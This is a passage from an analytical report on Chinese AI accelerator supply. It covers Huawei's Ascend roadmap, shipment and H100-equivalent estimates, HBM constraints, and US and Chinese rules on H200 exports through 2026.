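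Large systems also have more parts that can fail. Xu said that copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, while optical cables reach further but are less reliable. If an optical module lasted a million hours on average, a system with 40,000 of them would lose one about every 25 hours. Xu said that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by switching to a backup path within 100 billionths of a second.

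TechNode reports that a 4,096-chip system planned for the Ascend 960 would need about that many conventional modules. Huawei will instead use 5,500 larger units mounted close to the chips, which it says will save more than 550 kW (about 130 watts per chip) and keep the system available 99.8% of the time.

The chips use much more power than the optics do. Huawei's Atlas 650E server draws up to 14.5 kW, compared with 10.2 kW for Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server. It needs about 3.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same FP8 speed, but only about 1.2 times as much for the same memory bandwidth. The cabinets in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD draw about 100 kW each, so its 8,192 chips would need nearly 13 MW, not counting 32 cabinets of network equipment. The SuperPoD also takes up more floor space. Its 160 cabinets provide 16 exaFLOPS at FP4, while five of Nvidia's next-generation racks provide 18,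 according to Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*. McGuire considers China at least equal to the United States in electricity generation, so Chinese operators may be able to accept the higher power use.

Huawei's strategy requires far more chips than Nvidia's systems do, even by Huawei's own comparison. Xu said that the 8,192-chip system would have 6.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia system due in late 2026. The Nvidia system has 72 chips, which Huawei counted as 144 because each contains two logic dies. Huawei would use 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power, so each Nvidia chip would have about as much computing power as 17 of Huawei's 950DTs.

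The systems Huawei now offers are smaller than those Xu announced. Its product page describes an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with up to 1,024 chips. This is a single pod in the three-level design, so it does not need the top layer of switches. Xu had also planned to link 15,488 Ascend 960s, but the system Huawei presented in September 2026 links 4,096. Huawei may still deliver the larger versions, but the change suggests that they are hard to build or that customers have little need for them.

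### The roadmap to the Ascend 970

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next chips. It now plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Xu's 2025 roadmap had scheduled a single 960 chip for the fourth quarter of 2027.

| Chip | Planned release | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
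|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which relies on the technology site The Register. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will be twice as fast at FP4 as expected. If that means twice the 4 PFLOPS in Xu's roadmap, the chip would reach about 8 PFLOPS.

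Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The 970 would be Huawei's first chip to approach the speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier. Huawei lags less in memory bandwidth. Its 960DT would pass the B200's 8 TB/s little more than two years after the B200 came out. But Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has 22 TB/s, and Huawei may need foreign HBM to make the 960DT.

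The new dates make one of Epoch AI's forecasts look too pessimistic. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, which matches the ratio between a Rubin chip's 35 PFLOPS at FP4 and a 950's 2 PFLOPS. If the 960DT arrives on time with 4 PFLOPS, Nvidia's advantage would be about 9 times. McGuire, who similarly forecast an increase from 5 times to 17 times on the TPP measure, also assumed that no 960 would appear until late 2027.

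Huawei will have to get most of the improvement in its next chips from using more silicon in each one. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the Ascend 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 on N+4, which is only slightly denser. Unless the design improves, doubling a chip's speed on the same process takes roughly twice the area of logic dies. Each wafer would then yield half as many 960s as 950s, so the total computing power per wafer would hardly rise. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin is already twice as dense as N+3.

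Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors in the same area. Huawei reports 54% higher density and 41% lower power in its 2026 phone chip. AI chips are much harder to stack because their dies are larger and produce far more heat. If 70% of phone dies work, both dies are good in about half of stacks. If only 12% work, as for dies near the maximum size, both are good in about 1% of stacks, before any losses in bonding. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic made on a much denser process in 2028.

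## How much computing power domestic suppliers deliver

Chinese designers shipped about 1.65 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, or 41% of a market of about 4 million. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million and AMD about 160,000. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports these figures from the market research firm IDC. Huawei accounted for 812,000 of the domestic cards, Alibaba's T-Head for 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon for about 116,000 each.

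### What the shipment counts include

The published figures do not define a "card", which could mean a logic die, a finished chip or a board holding several chips. For Huawei it almost certainly means a finished chip. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI puts its production at 800,000. Those chips contained nearly 1.5 million logic dies, so a count of dies would have been far higher than the published 812,000.

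IDC also seems to count many weak chips. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025. If DIGITIMES counts Huawei's chips as IDC does, the other designers together shipped fewer than 100,000 high-end chips, compared with more than 800,000 cards in IDC's count.

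ChinaTalk estimated how many chips each Chinese designer had sold by early 2026 and converted them to H100e. The third column shows ChinaTalk's H100e total for each designer divided by the number of chips sold.

| Designer | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 0.15 | 71,000 |
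| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 27,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 0.13 | 26,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 0.19 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 0.18 | 10,000 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 0.24 | 6,000 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 0.15 | 4,000 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 0.19 | 2,000 |
| All | 2.4 million | 0.37 | 904,000 |

Huawei sold about half of these chips but supplied more than three-quarters of the computing power, because one 910C has as much computing power as five T-Head chips. ChinaTalk puts the total between 560,000 and 1.1 million H100e. The range is wide mainly because the factors for converting chips to H100e are uncertain, especially for Huawei's chips. The counts for several smaller designers stop in mid-2025 and are probably too low. For example, IDC's figures imply that MetaX shipped about 66,000 cards in 2025 alone. Correcting these counts would change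 the total little, since another 100,000 such chips would add only about 20,000 H100e.

At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the domestic cards in IDC's count for 2025 equal roughly 700,000 H100e, of which Huawei supplied about 560,000. IDC does not say which chips made up Nvidia's 2.2 million cards. If all of them were H20s, they would equal only 330,000 H100e, and domestic designers would have supplied about twice as much arithmetic speed as Nvidia with fewer cards. But the H20s would have had about two-thirds more total memory bandwidth, even if every domestic card had matched the 910C's 3.2 TB/s.

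Estimates of market share in 2025 also disagree. TrendForce estimated foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market at 34%, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, while IDC attributed 59% of cards to Nvidia and AMD. TrendForce expects the foreign share to fall to 21% in 2026, with domestic chip suppliers taking 56% and chips designed by Chinese internet companies for themselves taking 23%. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share alone at 54% in 2025 and forecast a fall to 8% in 2026, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the sales Huawei can count, according to Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). He gave no figures and said that Nvidia's share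 was hard to measure.

None of these shares shows whether China has enough chips. If all foreign suppliers left the market, the domestic share would rise to 100% even if domestic output did not grow.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The table converts each group to H100 equivalents (H100e) at Epoch AI's rates of 0.505 per 950 and 0.79 per 910C.

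| Chips | Number | H100e | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, with a combined computing power of 23 million H100e. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip would be six to seven times as fast, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure would be 6%.

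Huawei's chip count nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026 in these estimates, but its total computing power grows by only about 60%. The average computing power of an Ascend chip falls from about 0.69 to 0.59 H100 equivalents (H100e) because most of the new chips are 950s.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. Together with the 950PR, whose memory Chinese factories can also make, they make up 57% of Huawei's total. The other 43% needs foreign HBM. Some of the 910Cs probably also contain logic dies from TSMC, so Huawei's output in 2026 overstates what Chinese factories could sustain by themselves.

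Evidence from the autumn suggests that 880,000 H100e is too high. According to Huxiu, Xu said that not many 950PRs had reached the market. He also said that customers were still testing systems built on the 950DT, and that Huawei would not supply those systems in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027. Epoch AI counts chips when they are produced, so a chip finished in December 2026 counts toward 2026 even if the customer receives it in February. But if Huawei finishes no 950DTs before 2027, its total for 2026 falls to about 720,000 H100e. If it also makes only half the expected number of 950PRs, the total falls to about 530,000.

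Revenue forecasts also suggest that Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips may be too high. At the lowest 2026 prices that Reuters' sources gave for each chip, those chips would sell for about $20 billion. The website Aigazine reports a projection of roughly $12 billion for Huawei's accelerator revenue that year, and Morgan Stanley expected about $21 billion for all Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of the difference could come from discounts for large customers and from chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud business. The slower versions of the 950 would lower total computing power by up to another 12%. A range of 500,000 to 900,000 H100e fits this evidence better than a single figure near the top of that range.

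### Why the forecasts for 2026 differ

The forecasts range from 700,000 chips to more than 2 million. The H100e figures below use the conversion rates from the previous table.

| Forecast | What it covers | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's sources, in Gulf News | Huawei | 700,000 | 520,000–630,000 |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei | 1 million | 650,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
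| McGuire, high case | Huawei | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| DIGITIMES | High-end chips from all Chinese designers | 2.1 million | not given |

Bloomberg's sources said in September 2025 that Huawei would raise its output to as many as 1.6 million dies, including dies it already had in stock. They expected 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a newer chip with four. That makes 700,000 chips, less than half of Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million.

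Most of the remaining difference comes from the 950PR, which the sources' plan does not include. Without it, Epoch AI's estimate is 750,000 chips, close to the sources' 700,000. The four-die chip may be the 950DT under an earlier name. A purported photograph of the 950PR, which has the same logic dies as the 950DT, shows two logic dies between what seem to be separate input/output dies. The lower H100e figure in the table assumes that the four-die chip is a 950DT, and the higher figure assumes that it is twice as fast as a 910C.

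McGuire bases his median case on the higher public estimates of Huawei's production rather than on a count of its memory. For 2025, that case assumed 400,000 chips. He called his high case of 800,000 very aggressive, and it was four times what the US Commerce Department expected, but it turned out to be almost exactly right. The lower estimates were probably too low because Huawei could draw on stockpiles of TSMC dies and Korean memory, so it shipped many more chips than Chinese factories could have made without them. By 2027 both stockpiles should be nearly gone, and a forecast based on domestic factories will be less likely to be too low.

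His figures for 2027 look high given the likely supply of memory. In his median case, Huawei makes 2 million 950s that year. If they were all 950DTs with 96 GB each, they would need 192 million GB of HBM, but Chinese makers might supply Huawei with about 80 million GB. More than half of the chips would therefore have to be 950PRs or use foreign memory.

DIGITIMES's forecast covers every Chinese designer and expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market. If Huawei makes the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects, the other designers make about 620,000. If Huawei makes only slightly more than half of the total, they make about a million. These chips would add between 100,000 and 280,000 H100e if each is worth between 0.17 H100e, the average for non-Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count, and 0.26, the rate for Cambricon's chips. All Chinese designers would then produce between 600,000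 and 1.2 million H100e in 2026.

DIGITIMES also expects Chinese vendors to ship about 13% of the world's high-end accelerators. Their share of computing power is much smaller, since even 1.2 million H100 equivalents is only about 5% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone.

The Institute for Progress's ratio of 21 to 1 for 2026 compares the United States with China, while Epoch AI's figures give 26 to 1 for Nvidia against Huawei. The two results are compatible because the national comparison also includes China's smaller designers, which narrow the gap, and Google, AMD and other American designers, which widen it.

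### Output up to 2030

For later years, Epoch AI first estimates what Huawei could make using only HBM from Chinese factories. This estimate excludes stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM | 0.12 million H100e | about 1 million H100e |
| Nvidia's output | 23 million H100e | nearly 100 million H100e |
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
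| Nvidia's advantage in compute per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Nvidia's advantage in total compute | nearly 200× | about 100× |
| Nvidia's advantage in total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Multiplying the advantage in usable HBM by the advantage in compute per GB gives the advantage in total compute. Huawei gains a lot from better memory supply, but faster improvement in Nvidia's chips offsets much of that gain. These estimates are very uncertain, though Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

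Counting only chips made with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output grows about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, to about a million H100e. The 2026 figure of 880,000 H100e isn't directly comparable with the 2028 figure because it includes chips with memory from every source.

Huawei's designs limit that growth. The 96 GB version of the 950DT uses about 190 GB of HBM for each H100e of computing power, while the 960DT, with 288 GB, will use about 285. Chips with more memory can run larger models, but each stack of HBM then adds less computing power. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could use less memory per chip. It would then need more logic silicon for each GB, and SMIC's factories might limit production instead.

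Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 may leave out a large group of chips because it is based on Huawei's older roadmap, which did not include the Ascend 960PR. If the 960PR uses slower memory, as the 950PR probably does, and Huawei makes 750,000 of them in 2028, they would add about 760,000 H100e. Other Chinese designers would add almost half a million H100e if they turned their 35% share of CXMT's HBM into computing power as efficiently as Huawei does. Together, Chinese designers might produce about 1.5 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, or 2.2 million including the 960PR.

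Foreign memory could raise the total much further. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei's output in 2028 would reach roughly 11 million H100e, still about 11% of Nvidia's.

For 2030, Epoch AI offers a rough calculation instead of a full model. Its optimistic case assumes the eighteenfold increase in Chinese HBM wafers and that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980. Huawei has published no specifications for that chip, so Epoch AI assumes that chip speed doubles with each generation and that the 980 has 384 GB of memory. The result is 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12–18% of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028.

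That optimistic case depends on SMIC and its partners making enough logic silicon, as well as on the memory makers. An Ascend 980 with the assumed speed would count as about four H100e, so Huawei would need 3 to 4.5 million of them. Each would be eight times as fast as a 950 and, if SMIC's process becomes only 20% denser, would need as much silicon as about 13 of the 950's logic dies. At yields between 35% and 58%, Huawei would use roughly 40,000 to 97,000 advanced wafers a month, before any losses in packaging. China reportedly aims to reach 100,000 a month within a year or two, for all its advanced chips.

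### Bernstein's forecast of a surplus

Bernstein expects China's domestic production of AI chips to exceed its demand by 2028. According to Aigazine, the firm forecasts production of $39 billion and demand of $69 billion in 2027, followed by production of $91 billion and demand of $88 billion in 2028. Production would have to grow by 133% in one year while demand grew by 28%.

Bernstein's forecast surplus is only about 3% of demand, so an error of a few per cent in either its supply or its demand figure could turn it into a shortage. Analysts' forecasts differ by much more than that. Morgan Stanley expects a Chinese market of only $67 billion in 2030, with domestic companies supplying 86% of it, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be about $58 billion of domestic chips, far less than Bernstein expects for 2028.

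Bernstein's "demand" is also close to a forecast of sales. Its July 2025 report, *中国AI芯片大报告*, put Chinese demand for 2025 at $39.5 billion and assigned 37% of that to domestic vendors. Bernstein had made this projection before the United States banned the H20, so the figure measured what Chinese companies were likely to spend on the chips they could then buy. A company that wanted Blackwells but settled for H20s would count as fully supplied. After the United States allowed H20 sales again, Bernstein expected supply of $37 billion, leaving a shortage of only $2.5 billion.

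Spending in 2026 suggests that even the forecast for permitted chips is low. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are on course to invest about $140 billion together this year. If they spent half of that on AI chips, they alone would reach Bernstein's 2027 figure for the whole country. Some of the money pays for data centres abroad, but many other Chinese companies also buy chips.

Bernstein and Epoch AI base their supply estimates on different bottlenecks. Bernstein thought in July 2025 that foundries and advanced packaging were the main limits, and it expected 7 nm production to expand rapidly. Forecasts based only on logic capacity can be very large. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Most of those dies would be useless without memory. According to Zuhair's *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected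 to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*, Bernstein recognised Huawei's HBM shortage in a later forecast but assumed that suppliers would overcome it. Epoch AI instead derives its estimate from the number of memory wafers that Chinese factories are likely to start.

Converting Bernstein's dollar figure into computing power shows how much the assumption matters. At September 2026 prices, one H100e of computing power costs about $21,000 when bought as 910Cs and $73,000 when bought as 950DTs. Production worth $91 billion would therefore be about 4.4 million H100e at the lower price and 1.2 million at the higher one. Memory supply might allow 1.5 to 2.2 million H100e, and for that amount to be worth $91 billion, buyers in 2028 would have to pay two to three times the 910C's price for the same computing power. Prices that high would indicate scarcity, but Bernstein expects prices to fall because the shortage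 will end.

Epoch AI's estimate compares Huawei with Nvidia, which supplies most of the world. It does not measure Chinese demand, so it does not settle the question either. Huawei could produce 1% as much as Nvidia and still meet its customers' demand if that demand were low enough.

### Whether domestic supply can meet demand in 2026 and 2028

Domestic suppliers cannot meet demand in 2026. The 910C has sold out, and buyers are paying higher prices for chips that arrive late. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which would provide about twice as much computing power as all Chinese designers are likely to produce this year, although buyers may have inflated those orders. Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said in September that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand, according to 虎嗅网.

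Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, told reporters that six or seven Chinese laboratories would be training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. He said such models require clusters of about 200,000 chips, Huxiu reports, so seven clusters would take 1.4 million. Huawei sells these clusters, which gives Liao a reason to overstate the need. Even so, all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only one cluster and part of a second.

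On paper, domestic chips could already run the minimum workload by early 2026. ChinaTalk's figures put that workload at about 558,000 H100e installed, and 904,000 H100e of domestic chips had been sold by then. But the laboratories still trained mostly on Nvidia chips, and Ascends fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia chips do.

The estimates above can be added up for 2028. The 2027 figure assumes 80 million GB of Chinese HBM for Huawei, a proportional amount for other designers, and another 750,000 chips with slower memory.

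| Period | Domestic supply |
|---|---|
| Up to early 2026 | 0.9 million H100e |
| 2026 | 0.6–1.2 million |
| 2027 | 0.8–1.0 million |
| 2028 | 1.5–2.2 million |
| Total by the end of 2028 | 3.8–5.3 million |

If the minimum workload doubles every year, it will need about 4.5 million H100e by the end of 2028, which is within that range. If it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the recent growth rate of worldwide chip sales, it will need 8.7 million H100e. The sum also assumes that every chip sold since 2024 still works and that domestic chips perform as rated, so it is a generous estimate of domestic supply.

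Domestic suppliers could therefore cover the minimum in 2028 only if demand grows slowly or software keeps getting more work out of each chip. They are unlikely to meet market demand, which is larger, unless CXMT expands much faster than Epoch AI expects or Huawei finds a large new source of foreign memory. Xu expects the supply of AI chips to match demand worldwide in about 2029, and in China perhaps somewhat later, according to Huxiu.

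## Foreign chips sold legally to China

By early 2026, Chinese companies had legally bought nearly 2 million AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to ChinaTalk. These chips provide about 460,000 H100e of computing power, roughly half as much as all the domestic chips sold by then. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
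|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | up to October 2022 | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | from 2024 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,500 |
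| All | | 1.97 million | 0.24 | 463,000 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share. Sales of the A800, H800 and H20 are easier to count because Nvidia designed those chips for Chinese customers.

The MI308X figure looks too high. At 0.66 H100e, the chip would have a TPP of about 10,500, more than twice the threshold at which the October 2023 rule required a licence. But ChinaTalk describes it as AMD's equivalent of the H20, which Nvidia could sell without a licence. A chip just under that threshold counts as about 0.30 H100e, so 32,500 of them would provide less than 10,000 H100e. Correcting this would lower the overall total by less than 3%.

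These sales are also hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia sold only 1.5 million H20s from February 2024 to April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Most of the cards IDC counted were therefore probably other models, such as weaker workstation cards.

### How Nvidia adapted to each rule

To get around the October 2022 rule, Nvidia slowed only the links between chips, so an A800 counts as one A100 and an H800 as one H100. In the year before the next rule, Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s equivalent to about 155,000 H100s, more than twice what they had bought in the previous two years.

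The October 2023 rule limited arithmetic speed itself, so Nvidia had to cut it by 85% to make the H20. Nvidia sold 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s' combined arithmetic speed was less than twice that of the H800s. The rule set no limit on memory, and the H20s sold by April 2025 can together read as much data from memory per second as about 1.8 million H100s. The rule therefore restricted training much more than inference.

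In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. Until then, legal purchases had kept growing despite the controls. They averaged about 2,600 H100e a month before October 2022, 13,000 under the first rule and 16,000 while the H20 was on sale. Chinese demand was growing too, so the increase doesn't mean the rules had no effect.

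### What the American rule requires

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Instead of presuming refusal, officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip meets two limits:

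TPP below 21,000

Total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s

The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is just within them, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both, with a TPP of 54,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. The bandwidth limit covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot avoid it by moving the memory elsewhere on the board.

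The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial, as does a supplier shipping them to China directly from a third country.

To qualify, the exporter must also certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users;
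- its exports of the product to China and Macau amount to no more than half of what it has shipped to American users;
- no military or weapons-related user will receive the chips or gain remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own cloud customers, and the exporter has given BIS a list of intended remote users based in China, Russia and several other countries;
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment in the United States before it leaves.

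The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. It must have no financial interest in the exporter or the buyer, and BIS can withdraw its approval at any time.

BIS measures the 50% cap in TPP, but every chip of a given model has the same TPP, so the cap works out to a number of chips:

Maximum exports to China and Macau = 0.5 × chips of the same model shipped to American users since its launch

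To export 600,000 H200s, for example, Nvidia must have shipped at least 1.2 million to American users. The count includes sales since 2024, so Nvidia starts with a large allowance. The allowance will probably grow slowly, because American buyers have largely moved to Blackwell chips.

The cap also prevents Nvidia from getting the lenient review for a new chip made only for China, as the A800, H800 and H20 were. Such a chip would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States already when the rule appeared.

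The certification on American supply could be much stricter than the cap. It covers orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, so a delayed Blackwell order could in principle block a sale of H200s. But the text allows for "normal lead times", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides how strictly to read it. In the bureau's announcement of the rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Kessler later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

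### How the government collects its 25%

The BIS rule has no provision on payment. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump promised the United States 25% of the proceeds and called the payment a tariff. In practice, the government charges a 25% tariff on eligible chips when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), published by AsiaOne.

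TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would not normally pass through the United States. The testing requirement means it has to, and the tariff then applies. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country. If the tariff were based on the final sale price, H200 sales of $2.4 billion would bring in about $600 million.

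### China's limits on imports

A sale needs an American licence, but China's government also decides which foreign chips may enter the country. In mid-2025, the United States allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again, but China's internet regulator then summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials urged companies not to buy it.

China also resisted the H200. By the time BIS published its rule, the White House adviser David Sacks had said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China's government wants to depend less on American technology, but its companies need more computing power than domestic suppliers can provide. The government compromised by deciding to allow in small numbers of H200s for the work that domestic chips do worst.

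In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but the government wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), another Reuters report, relays these details from The Information.

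The first H200s arrived in August under import licences that China granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by early November. That is about a tenth of the reported allowance, so the two accounts are consistent.

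The American rule makes it difficult to keep the chips outside the mainland because it discourages sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Hong Kong may be the exception. American export rules treat it as part of China, so BIS can license sales there under the lenient policy, but the chips still need Chinese permission to enter the mainland. This may explain why about 600,000 H200s had reportedly accumulated in Hong Kong by November. In 2026, the American rule described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) also made it harder to rent chips in other countries.

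High prices on the mainland suggest that the import limits, rather than weak demand, kept sales low, because buyers who could easily get licensed chips would have no reason to pay them. In October a Chinese university bought two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Nvidia's reported price for a licensed H200 is about $27,000. Sellers were also asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

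Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that American restrictions cut the company's share of China's AI data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. But in 2026, at least, Chinese policy limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip more than American policy did.

### From the first licences to the halt

Almost nothing reached Chinese buyers in the first seven months after Trump's announcement. Nvidia paused production of H200s for China in March 2026. According to BIS records that a congressional committee released in November, companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The records, dated 11 May, list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped."

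| Buyer | Nvidia chips licensed | AMD chips licensed |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |

The licences EconoTimes lists cover 572,000 chips, slightly more than half of them from AMD. If the 879,000 chips were all H200s or MI325Xs, they would provide between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100e, at least twice the computing power of the legal sales in ChinaTalk's count. They may include weaker chips, which would lower the figure.

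The committee objected that some approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on an American government list of Chinese military companies. The BIS rule bars sales to military users, but it relies on the definition in the export regulations, which is separate from the list. BIS could therefore license sales to these companies without breaking its own rule, although their listing raises the question of how well BIS can check how they use the chips.

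On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then, BIS had licensed more buyers, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Sales grew only after China began to approve imports. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China.

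Nvidia announced that figure in a call on 17 November, and said in the call that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reports. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

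The simplest explanation is that Nvidia had little reason to send more chips if 600,000 unsold H200s were already in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Politics may also have contributed. Huang had resigned the week before, and members of Congress were investigating Nvidia's business with China. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He could have been referring to pressure from either government.

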